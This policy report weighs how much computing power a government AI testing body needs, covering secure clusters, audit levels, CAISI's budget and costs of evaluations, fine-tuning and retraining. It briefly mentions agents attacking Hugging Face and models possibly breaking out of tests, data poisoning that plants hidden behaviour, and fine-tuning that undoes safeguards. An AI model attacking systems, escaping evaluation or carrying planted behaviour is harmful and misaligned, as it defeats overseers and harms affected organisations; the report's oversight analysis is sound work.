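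Building in stages works better if each stage is fully secure and only the size grows. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some cannot be added later. Harris and Harris warn that essential infrastructure takes years to procure. A government that opened an ordinary cluster and planned to upgrade it to SL5 might have to build it twice. Official guidance on what to build is also at an early stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft that was open for comment until September, analyses the threats to AI data centres and the gaps in their security.

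Evaluators could also test models at the lab. The Institute for Progress wants CAISI to place staff inside frontier companies, though mainly to see what the companies are working on. Testing at the lab creates no new copy of the weights, but it leaves the problem of classified questions. Secure enclaves might eventually help, because these protected areas of a processor can run a test without letting either side see the other's secrets. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small trial of the method with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. In mid-2024, RAND's experts thought the underlying technology was very promising but not ready for routine use.

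The strongest reply to the objection is to make the government's copy the safest one. The Institute for Progress recommended in 2026 that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and federally funded research centres write security guidelines for model weights and test them in a government facility built to SL4 or SL5. Labs could then move their most sensitive weights there if the risk of theft became serious enough. Evaluators could also test new models there with less risk of the models breaking out, which has mattered more since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

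RAND has become more optimistic that such a cluster can be built. In 2024 it considered SL5 "currently not possible", but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) presents a design for an SL5 facility that runs trained models. The design divides the system into parts connected by data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction. According to the Institute for Progress, RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million and a full-scale version $277–345 million. The institute also reports that RAND believes existing chips will do and that "no fundamental research breakthroughs are required".

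These are the designers' own estimates for a building that does not yet exist. Building the cheaper version would still be a good way to test the theft objection. A government could put a worthless file the size of a frontier model inside and have its best hackers try to steal it. If they failed after a serious attempt, the objection would be much weaker, and labs would have more reason to hand over real weights. If they succeeded, the government would have spent perhaps $50 million to avoid the much worse loss of having real weights stolen.

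### What a small cluster could not do

A cluster of this size could not train a frontier model or repeat a lab's whole training run, since a run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold would take 512 GPUs about 16 years. Re-running small parts of a run is more realistic. The cluster could also be too small to review even 1% of what a big lab's AI agents write.

A testing cluster also could not find computers that a lab or a foreign government had failed to declare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats this as a separate task from checking how declared computers are used. The Institute for Progress would have intelligence agencies find foreign data centres using satellite images, infrared sensing, informants and records of chip sales.

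The security that protects the weights also makes the cluster's findings harder to check. The Institute for Progress notes a trade-off between making a data centre verifiable to outsiders and securing it to SL5, because some verification devices give attackers another way in. Academics and foreign governments would have to take much of what CAISI+ reported on trust, as they now do with the labs' reports. Publishing methods and unclassified results would help, though perhaps least with nuclear and biological tests.

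Evaluators could use the cluster to test only the models a lab gave them. Even a detailed examination of those models' weights would not show whether the lab was using a different version internally or had a stronger model it hadn't disclosed.

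## The case for putting access, staff and legal powers before hardware

Because of these limits, some people would spend the money elsewhere first. They think a large GPU cluster would be of little use to a regulator without good access, expert staff and a legal right to demand answers, and that a regulator with all three would need few GPUs.

### What GPUs cannot find out

A government that had a model's weights could repeat the lab's safety tests, but it would learn only about that model at the time of the test. It would not learn whether the lab takes the same care with everything it builds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways in which a correct test can lead to a wrong conclusion about the lab. The lab may run a riskier model elsewhere, such as an internal research version or a special version for one customer. It may loosen a filter or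 add a tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may carry them out once the lab builds it into an agent that works through many steps. Or the lab may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly.

GPUs would help a government test the agent, but discovering the hidden model, the loosened filter or the badly guarded weights would require the company's records, interviews with staff, and the right to look at systems the company had not offered for testing.

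Some of the most useful records concern the lab's own compute. An auditor can add up the GPU-hours a company had available and compare them with the jobs it declared. A lab with 100,000 GPUs has 876 million GPU-hours in a year. If its declared jobs come to 800 million, the missing 76 million would be enough for a secret training run at the 10^26 FLOP threshold. An auditor can do this arithmetic without a cluster, provided the company's records are accurate. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of accounting technically challenging and expect less intensive audits to take a company's compute figures on trust.

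A lab can also refuse to hand over its records. When a company withholds information without a good reason, financial auditors count that against it, and Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to do the same. This practice would put pressure on a lab whose customers and insurers read the audit. But a lab that could withstand a bad report would still withhold its records unless the law required it to hand them over.

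Documents cover only the tests that the lab chose to run, so a regulator that relied on them would miss any dangerous ability the lab hadn't looked for. Even if access, staff and legal powers come first, the regulator therefore needs some compute for tests of its own. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have enough compute for evaluations and re-runs. They expect automation to make audits cheaper, but say higher stakes may justify spending more on compute, which could cancel the saving.

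### How an $84 million testing centre would divide its money

The Institute for Progress estimated in 2026 what CAISI would need to carry out every task assigned to it in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. CAISI had about $15 million available that fiscal year: $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a federal technology fund, as half of a $10 million loan that covered two years. The institute estimated that a "limited" centre, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would cost $26 million a year, and that an "equipped" centre, able to carry out every task, would cost $84 million.

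Of the $84 million, $24.6 million would go to developing evaluations and standards, and $13.7 million to running evaluations and monitoring the field. Another $10.2 million would go to sharing the findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million to bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million would cover support staff, overheads, outside contractors and compute.

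The institute sets compute at 8% of the cost of personnel and overheads, and contracting at 10%, so the whole budget is 1.18 times that cost. With a total of $84 million, personnel and overheads come to about $71 million and compute to about $5.7 million a year. The institute allows roughly $350,000 a year for each employee, including overheads, so the compute budget would pay for about 16 people. The limited centre would have about $1.8 million for compute.

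Current rental prices show how many GPUs that would rent. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two October prices for the H100, a previous-generation GPU, and its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices for two newer chips. Renting one GPU for a full year means paying for 8,760 hours.

| GPU | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of one GPU for a year | GPUs that $5.7 million would rent all year |
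|---|---|---|---|
| H100, price in actual deals | $2.74 | $24,000 | about 240 |
| H100, median advertised price | $3.53 | $31,000 | about 180 |
| B200, implied price | $9.52 | $83,000 | about 70 |
| B300, implied price | $10.85 | $95,000 | about 60 |

The equipped centre could rent an H100 cluster in the lower half of the CAISI+ memo's range of 128 to 512 GPUs. It could afford far fewer newer chips, though each does more work. If CAISI bought tokens instead, the same money would cover about 34,000 attempts at UK AISI's hardest cyber range at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price, or 14 inquiries that each cost as much as the one into the Hugging Face attack.

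These figures exclude the cost of the secure building, and the institute's categories for CAISI's annual budget have no separate line for it. RAND estimates that a proof of concept would cost $37–50 million, equal to between six and nine years of the compute budget.

The 8% is also a budgeting ratio, not a sum of the compute that each test would use. The institute talked to people at leading evaluation organisations and compared its estimates with staffing at similar bodies, but the ratio could easily be wrong. If CAISI needed ten times as much compute, the total would rise from $84 million to about $135 million, and staff and overheads would still cost more than GPUs. The costing is therefore fairly good evidence that an evaluator spends most of its budget on staff, but weaker evidence that a couple of hundred GPUs are enough.

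CAISI's actual funding is far below either version. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, puts it at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. The Institute for Progress calculates that the United States would spend $850 million on this work if it spent the same share of its government budget as Britain does.

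The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027. In June, a House committee approved a bill to authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, told a hearing in July that the need was closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House Republican AI bill that he co-wrote would provide that much each year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), but neither bill has become law.

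If CAISI spent the same share of its $10 million annual budget on compute as the institute does, it would have about $680,000, enough to rent 28 H100s. Buying 512 of them for $15 million would use up a year and a half of its appropriation and leave no money for staff to run them, so CAISI has to put staff first for practical reasons.

### Private auditors under public rules

Governments could also leave most of the checking to others. Miles Brundage led the 2020 report that asked governments to fund compute for academics. In the 2026 paper, he and his colleagues give the main role to private auditors. These companies and nonprofits would see a lab's confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders could rely on. Brundage and his colleagues doubt that most governments can hire and retain enough specialists and keep up with the labs. Governments would still set minimum standards,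 accredit or supervise the auditors, and penalise negligent ones, much as they do in financial auditing.

The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which state how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors could see | What they could catch | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an API; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000–600,000 |
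| AAL-2 | Several months | Compute records, samples of training logs, staff across the company | Carelessness; results the lab picked because they looked good | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, including their internals; any decision or process | Most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate, well-resourced deception | Several million dollars a year |

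Brundage and colleagues estimate the costs "with very high uncertainty". In January 2026 they thought that only the first level, AAL-1, was achievable immediately, and that the top two might become possible during 2027 if serious investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The levels differ mainly in what the auditor may look at and for how long. At every level, auditors need enough compute, software tools and technical help from the lab.

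They also argue that private auditing would spread power. Governments already make the rules, enforce them and run national security policy. If they did all the auditing too, one institution would control nearly all AI oversight. Private auditors have different incentives and make different mistakes. A minister who wanted to suppress an awkward finding would also have to silence several organisations instead of one.

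That holds only if the auditors don't depend on the labs. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. Other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An auditor with equal fees from every client would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and eleven to stay below 10%. There may not be that many frontier labs willing to pay for an audit, so the auditor would need either other business or a higher limit, which Brundage and colleagues suggest might be necessary. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in the labs.

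The paper's remedies include banning lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit, requiring a waiting period before people move between labs and auditors, and finding someone other than the lab to pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues wanted progress on the payment problem by the end of 2026. Without that progress, private auditing could shift power from the state to the labs. Some of the paper's contributors work at organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, which gives them an interest in the proposal as well as knowledge of the work.

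Governments would still need experts who can judge the auditors. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US board that has overseen accounting firms since the Enron scandal. Its inspectors would have to recognise when an auditor had set a model's token budget too low or missed a bug in the test environment, which is hard for anyone who has never run such a test. They would sometimes want to repeat a test, which would take compute. Brundage and colleagues also think a purely private system would be inadequate, and that AAL-4 would probably need government involvement for access to national security information. Private auditing could therefore make the government's testing team smaller, but the government would still need a team and some compute.

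### Chips that age and engineers who leave

A government that takes three years to approve and build a cluster may open it with chips that the labs have already replaced. In *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, Sarı (2026) found that between October 2024 and November 2026 the median posted price of the oldest group of GPUs fell 40%, to $1.06 an hour, while the median for the newest group rose to $5.45.

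But GPUs have recently held their value better than this objection implies. In the same index, the price of chips dating from 2020 to 2023, which include the H100, rose slightly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing that H100 rents had risen 35% since the start of 2026. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than in January.

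Renting an H100 for fifteen months at October's price would cost as much as buying one at its 2024 retail price of about $30,000, not counting electricity and staff. A cluster in constant use could pay for itself well before it became obsolete. If it ran only one week in four, it would take five years to pay for itself.

High rents reflect a shortage, which could end. The shortage also makes it riskier to own no machines and rely on renting them in an emergency. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compared renting a cluster in 2026 to trying to buy drugs. An old chip that still earns money serving a small model may have too little memory to run the largest models efficiently. Buying chips in batches over time would reduce this problem, since part of the cluster would always be fairly new.

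Engineers are harder to replace than chips. Lockwood's *A critique of the call for public AI* calls the workforce the biggest hurdle. Lockwood, who has worked on government supercomputers and in the AI industry, was responding to a 2024 Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper that argued for the US government to build its own AI, from chips to applications. The paper expressed hope for "more affordable mission-driven staff", but Lockwood replied that such people do not exist in AI. To compete, the government would have to pay some engineers more than the president earns. It would also have to offer a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. Lockwood thinks slow decisions and colleagues who cannot be fired would drive good engineers out.

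Officials largely agree that technical staff are hard to recruit. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the July hearing that the people CAISI needs could easily earn more elsewhere, according to FedScoop. He wanted them to come for "tours of duty". The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* blames federal hiring rules for making it hard to recruit and keep top technical staff. Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, adds that regulators also need people who know how the companies and their markets work, and that this combination is even rarer than technical skill alone.

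The difficulty of hiring engineers is a stronger objection to a large public AI programme than to a testing cluster. Clark thought two engineers could look after a cluster for the British taskforce, while the equipped CAISI would employ about 185 people at the institute's average cost. The objection applies at least as much to a plan that puts staff first, because if the government can't hire engineers, it won't have a useful inspectorate or a useful cluster.

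There is some evidence that governments can hire technical staff. UK AISI has more than 100. The Institute for Progress budgets for an average salary of $195,200, the top of the normal federal scale, and points to special pay rules that allow more for senior researchers. Labs may offer more than this, but a testing centre doesn't need to hire most of the people labs also want.

Lockwood favors partnership. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation already pay contractors to run national supercomputers, and much of the software that AI companies use is open for anyone to inspect and improve. Lockwood calls it "not tractable" for the government to compete with the largest companies at building frontier models in order to examine them. That is probably right, given the cost of frontier training, but a government can examine models it did not train.

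Partnership also suits oversight less well than science. A research laboratory can share its supplier's goals, while an inspector sometimes has to publish things its partner would rather keep quiet. Lockwood also asserts that the sites where companies train frontier models are at least as secure as classified data centres, which conflicts with Thiergart's much lower estimate of the labs' security.

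Lockwood points out that government GPUs can sit idle for days or weeks when Congress fails to pass a budget. If CAISI rented 240 H100s, a six-week shutdown would waste about $660,000. The missed tests would be a bigger loss, and sending the staff home would also stop testing. Multi-year funding would protect both the GPUs and the staff.

### Money for the same companies

Most of the money spent on public compute would go to the AI industry, even though public compute is meant to make governments less dependent on it. The Vanderbilt paper criticizes an ecosystem with one GPU manufacturer and three big cloud providers. A government that builds a cluster becomes another customer of these companies. Lockwood objects that AMD also makes GPUs, but notes that rival chip designers all rely on the same manufacturer, TSMC.

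This is a serious objection to a programme to build public frontier models, because billions of dollars would strengthen the companies that the programme was meant to counterbalance. A testing cluster is too small to have that effect. Elon Musk said in 2026 that SpaceX had raised $40 billion in debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres. That is about 7,000 times the equipped CAISI's yearly compute budget.

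Who can see the tests matters more for oversight. Google and Microsoft both rent out computers and develop AI models, so a regulator that rented from one of them might be testing a company's model on that company's own machines, or on a competitor's. It could avoid this by using a cloud provider that builds no models, or by owning a few servers. A regulator with only staff and an API account has a worse version of this problem, because it pays the lab for every token and sends its questions to the lab's servers.

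### When the state controls the machine

A government testing cluster would hold some of the most capable models, often with their safeguards off, and its staff would be skilled at getting those models to break into networks. An intelligence agency could use the same machines and people to carry out attacks. Companies can set terms for how customers use their models, but a government that had the weights could in practice ignore those terms, and if the work was classified, few people would know how it used the models.

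Clark warned about this in general terms in a 2024 essay on OpenAI's decision, five years earlier, to hold back its full GPT-2 model. In a passage quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog, Clark wrote that "policy is a ratchet", meaning that governments rarely give powers back, so the powers they get today are the least they will have in future. In a longer extract in *GPT2 five years on*, Clark added that the more a proposal focuses on risk, the more power it tends to give a regulator. Clark still wanted governments to monitor AI and measure what it can do.

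Clark's warning applies even more to legal powers than to GPUs, because a right to demand a company's files is the kind of power he had in mind. People who want legal powers before hardware therefore have to answer him too. But a cluster has its own danger, because officials may be able to put it to a new use without asking the legislature.

Lockwood also doubts that public ownership would keep private interests out. The Vanderbilt paper says a public system would be free of conflicts of interest and the whims of powerful citizens. Lockwood finds this absurd, given how American politicians fund their campaigns.

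Recent events at CAISI make these worries less hypothetical. In October 2026, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relaying a report by The Information. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that its officials had been asked to report informally to the White House. Critics feared that political appointees might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money.

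Neither report describes anyone changing a finding. But the office came under this pressure with a budget of $10 million a year, so keeping a regulator short of GPUs does little to protect it from political control. Private auditors who publish separately would help more, as would a director whom the president cannot easily dismiss. A law could restrict the cluster to testing, require staff to delete a lab's weights after each evaluation, and let inspectors from outside the executive branch read the logs. These rules would be easier to enforce on one small site than on a national network of public supercomputers.

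Waiting has risks for liberty as well. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in June 2026 that governments' early steps were at least a year behind the technology, and listed the balance of power between state and society among the policy areas that need rethinking. Brundage and colleagues note that the United States began requiring approval before new medicines could be sold only after one killed more than 100 people in 1937. If Clark is right that governments keep the powers they get, it matters a great deal whether legislators write those powers before a disaster or in the weeks after one. A narrow right to inspect, with an expiry date, would be much easier to pass before a disaster than after one.

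## How much computing power each kind of test needs

The tests an evaluator runs are a firmer basis for estimating its compute than the Institute for Progress's 8% ratio. The cheapest test is a short list of questions, which an evaluator can often put to a model for less than $100. The most expensive is a repeat of a lab's whole training run, which could cost billions. Between these, costs rise as evaluators go from using a model to hosting it, altering it and training new ones.

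### Three formulas and an example

Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, which here means the same as its number of weights. Many of the largest models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and engineers call these the active parameters. Three rules of thumb give a rough idea of what a test needs:

- Running a model: FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens
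- Training a model: FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens (counting only active parameters)
- Holding a model in memory: bytes ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter

Running a model takes one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. Training takes about three times as much computation per token, because the computer also has to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

A hypothetical model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes (GB). Holding it requires about 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, such as the H100. Retraining the whole model takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the cluster also has to store a more precise copy of each parameter, the latest correction to it, and running averages of past corrections. That comes to 16,000 GB, or 200 GPUs.

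Suppose evaluators make 10,000 attempts at various tasks, using 10 million tokens each. Processing those 100 billion tokens would take 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If each GPU performs 2 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about a fifth of its peak speed, 256 GPUs would finish in 4.5 days. That is about 28,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $76,000 at October's H100 rental price.

This estimate may be too high, because it assumes the server processes every token from scratch. An agent usually sends its history back to the model at each step, and evaluators count those tokens again each time, but a server can save and reuse most of its earlier calculations. CAISI lists the price of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro as $1.74 per million tokens of new input and $0.0145 per million for input the server has already processed.

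The estimate may also be too low. It leaves out the memory that holds each agent's history, the extra arithmetic that long texts require, and the time GPUs sit idle while an agent waits for its tools. It also omits failed runs, the models that grade answers, and the ordinary servers that simulate a company network. A real test could easily use several times more or less compute than the formulas predict, but the formulas are accurate enough to distinguish a job that needs 20 GPUs from one that needs 20,000.

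### Question sets

A black-box question set requires only API access. *Knowing When to Stop* uses a test of 200 questions, each asked ten times, as a representative case. If the average answer takes 10,000 tokens, the whole test uses 20 million tokens, which the illustrative model could process in about six GPU-hours.

Tests need more computing power if evaluators let the model think for longer and revise its answers. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a UK AISI study, used 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level problems. It gave each model five attempts at each question, with up to 5 million tokens per attempt instead of the usual 64,000 or so. One model could therefore use 2.5 billion tokens, which would take only about 700 GPU-hours for the illustrative model.

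Evaluators can often save money by using fewer test questions. Research on HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, found that it could have ranked the models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less compute, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). UK AISI has released software that stops a test once the score is precise enough. On public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97%, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*.

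Finding a rare danger is harder than ranking models. If a model gives useful help with a weapon once in 500 attempts, an evaluator who stops after 100 will miss it about four times in five. To guard against this, AISI's software requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%.

### A long agent test: Zero Energy

Agent tests need the same kind of access but more compute, because the model may work for hours. On December 1, UK AISI published the results of its hardest agent test in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

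Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its defences. The network has separate sections for corporate, management and research systems. The model starts on a machine with access to the network but no login details, and has to take administrative control of the research section. Mathur writes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI kept internet access off throughout.

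Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted way in. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the official reviewers had not found a complete route to the target, and that AISI expected no public model to finish the test in 2026.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168 at OpenAI's public prices, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429 on the same basis. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

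Twelve runs at the median use about 880 million tokens, or roughly 240 GPU-hours for the illustrative model. AISI took five months to build the range. At the Institute for Progress's all-in rate of $350,000 a year, one engineer would cost about $146,000 over that time. This is about 70 times the price of the tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs, and AISI probably needed more than one engineer.

The router bug makes the result less impressive as a break-in, and the simulated company was small, with no cloud services or real users, but neither changes the cost estimate much. Mathur reports that the next version will have two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, which might double the number of runs and still leave the bill in the thousands of dollars.

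AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Using more compute on the same test would reveal little about a model that succeeds every time. The extra compute is more useful for models that fail, and failed attempts often use a lot of it because the model keeps working until its budget runs out.

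### How scores rise with the token budget

McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits of 5 million to 100 million tokens per attempt, often ten to a thousand times the usual limits. Scores in mathematics, software and hacking kept rising well past the usual limits, and newer models generally scored higher when the limits were large. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two sets of software tasks by about 25%, according to AISI.

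Some of this gain came from feedback. In half of the main experiment, the researchers told the model whether each answer was right and let it try again, up to 999 times. All the hacking tests worked this way too. This is fairly realistic for hacking, because a hacker also finds out whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic for medical or scientific questions, where the right answer may be unknown.

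In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That is 25 points over about 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern held, reaching 40% would take about 180 million tokens per attempt. An evaluator can therefore keep finding more ability by raising the budget, but each further gain of the same size takes more tokens than the last.

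Single attempts are still cheap. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60. The total grows because evaluators need many tasks and several attempts at each. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks, with 50 million tokens per run, which comes to 535 runs and up to 27 billion tokens. At $10 to $60 a run, it would cost between $5,000 and $32,000. Running it on the illustrative model would take 256 GPUs a little over a day.

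Broader sets of tests cost more. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), an academic project, spent about $40,000 to run nine models once on nine benchmarks, according to Hugging Face. Running everything eight times would give much more reliable results but cost about $320,000. A single benchmark can also be expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 per setting on a benchmark that tests whether models can work out unfamiliar games.

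The $320,000 version would take 6% of the equipped CAISI's annual compute budget, but nearly half of the $680,000 a year that today's CAISI could spend on compute.

Spending more doesn't always help. The most expensive ARC setting scored 35%, while the cheapest scored nearly 99%. On a web-browsing benchmark in HAL, one agent scored 40% for $1,577 and another scored 42% for $171. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared attack and defence tasks in cybersecurity. Larger budgets raised scores on the attack tasks, but on the defence tasks the extra budget often went to more searches after the agent had missed the important clue. Evaluators who want to find a model's limits should therefore try several budgets and different tools before using the largest budget.

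### Hosting the model

White-box and classified tests generally require the government to host the model. In April 2026, CAISI hosted DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights are public, on rented cloud GPUs (H200s and B200s). The model has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to Digital Today. At one byte per parameter, the weights would fill 20 GPUs that have 80 GB of memory each. Three servers with eight H100s each would leave some room for the model's working memory and cost about $22,000 to rent for two weeks.

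In DeepSeek's own tests, the model performed about as well as American models released two months earlier. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks, including two with private questions that the model was unlikely to have seen in training, and found it was closer to a model released eight months earlier. Hosting a model on a few rented servers can therefore be enough to challenge the developer's account of it.

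Hosting also takes engineering work. A model run with the wrong settings can look weaker than it is, so CAISI first reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup. A government that can't do this might mistake an error in its own setup for a weakness in the model.

CAISI's token budgets were fairly small. It allowed 1 million tokens per attempt on its hacking tasks, counting some kinds of token more heavily than others, and estimated DeepSeek's score from only some of those tasks. UK AISI's hacking tests put the same model four to seven months behind the leaders. In such tests, AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. CAISI's figure also covers mathematics, science and other subjects, so the difference in budgets may not explain why the two estimates differ.

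### Training the model further

A model may fail a test because nobody has trained it for that kind of task, or because the lab trained it to refuse. An evaluator who has the weights, or access to a training interface run by the lab, can train the model a little more and repeat the test.

For the illustrative model, memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Training it on another billion tokens would take 6 × 10^20 FLOP. GPUs usually reach a higher share of their peak speed in training, so at an assumed 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per GPU, the job would take about 420 GPU-hours and cost less than $1,200. But the evaluator would need at least 200 GPUs to hold everything in memory, even though they would finish in about two hours.

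A cluster with 128 H100s, the low end of the CAISI+ memo's range, is therefore too small for full retraining, but one with 256 is large enough. Evaluators need far fewer GPUs if they freeze the original parameters and train a small set of new ones. This takes close to the same amount of memory as running the model, though it may bring out less of the model's ability. Newer GPUs also have more memory, so fewer of them could hold the same model.

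*Cyber-Zero* (2025) further trained an open model with 14 billion parameters to solve hacking problems, which raised its single-attempt success rate on one benchmark from 2.0% to 7.7%. A second attempt raised the original model's rate only to 3.0%, and the trained model stayed ahead when both had up to five attempts. Full training of a model this size takes about 224 GB of memory, so it fits on three 80 GB GPUs.

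It isn't clear how much of that gain was hidden ability rather than new skill. The distinction may not matter much to a government worried about misuse, because anyone who stole the weights could do the same training. But the result comes from a small model in 2025, and a frontier model already trained heavily on hacking might gain much less.

Further training can also test a safeguard. UK AISI studied open-weight protein models whose developers had removed dangerous biological data before training. In October 2026, AISI reported that removing the data worked well, but that further training might undo the effect.

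### Safety experiments that train many models

Researchers can't tell from a finished model how it would have turned out with different training. To learn whether removing dangerous data works, they have to train some models with the data and some without, usually several of each because results vary between runs. UK AISI faced a similar problem in October 2025, when it worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute to study how attackers could plant hidden behaviour in a model by tampering with its training data. AISI concluded that such attacks may be easier than people had believed.

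A government doesn't need a lab's permission to do such work on its own small models, but it needs many more GPU-hours. Suppose an experiment trains 50 models with 7 billion parameters each, on 20 tokens per parameter. Training each model takes about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and training all 50 would take around 200,000 GPU-hours. A cluster of 256 GPUs would take 33 days, and renting it for that time would cost about $560,000.

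If the models were ten times larger and the training data grew in proportion, the experiment would take 100 times as much compute. The same 256 GPUs would need about nine years, while 5,000 GPUs could finish in under six months. Researchers therefore train small models and hope the results also apply to large ones. Only a lab or a government with thousands of GPUs can check whether they do.

Some tests of AI agents also involve training, because the agent has to do machine-learning research. METR's RE-Bench gives agents seven research problems and up to six H100s for eight hours on each. Hugging Face calculates that running the whole set once takes between 56 and 336 GPU-hours. MLE-Bench, an OpenAI test built from 75 data-science competitions, takes 1,800 GPU-hours on an older type of chip. Ten repetitions of either would fit on a small cluster. But evaluators can't shorten these tests much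 by choosing fewer questions, since each problem requires a training run.

As agents get better at research, evaluators may want to give them problems closer to what labs work on. An agent that could improve a frontier model's training might need thousands of GPUs to show it. A government that tested agents only on small problems could miss this ability, or have to infer it from their results on those problems.

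### Repeating a full training run

To repeat a lab's training run, a government would need the lab's data, code and settings as well as GPUs. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be ten times the Biden administration's reporting threshold. At 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second per GPU, it would take about 14.5 years on 5,444 GPUs, roughly the number in Isambard-AI. That is nearly 700 million GPU-hours, which would cost $1.9 billion at October's H100 price.

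Retraining the illustrative model from scratch would be much cheaper than repeating a 10^27 FLOP training run, a scale it would reach only if it trained on about 1.7 quadrillion tokens. If it trained on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed figure, training would take 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and 5,444 GPUs could repeat it in about three months for $34 million. A rich government could do this once, but using a national supercomputer for three months to check one company's account of its training would rarely be worth it.

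Each figure covers only one successful run. Labs also run experiments beforehand, abandon some attempts, and train the finished model further on particular skills. Checking all of that would take far more compute. Re-running short stretches of training is the only affordable version of this test.

### Whether costs are rising

The cost of a given test usually falls. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy for 39% of what GPT-6 Astra's median run cost. But once models solve every task in a set, evaluators need harder ones, which are usually longer. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model scored 100% on the company's short network-attack tasks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

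Longer tasks take more tokens. In the data behind AISI's rule of thumb, the number of tokens an agent needs is proportional to the time a skilled person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1. The institute had also estimated that the length of hacking tasks models can do doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. If both trends continue, the tokens needed per attempt at the longest tasks models can do will multiply by between 3.5 and 6 each year. This projection is rough because new models often need fewer tokens for the same task.

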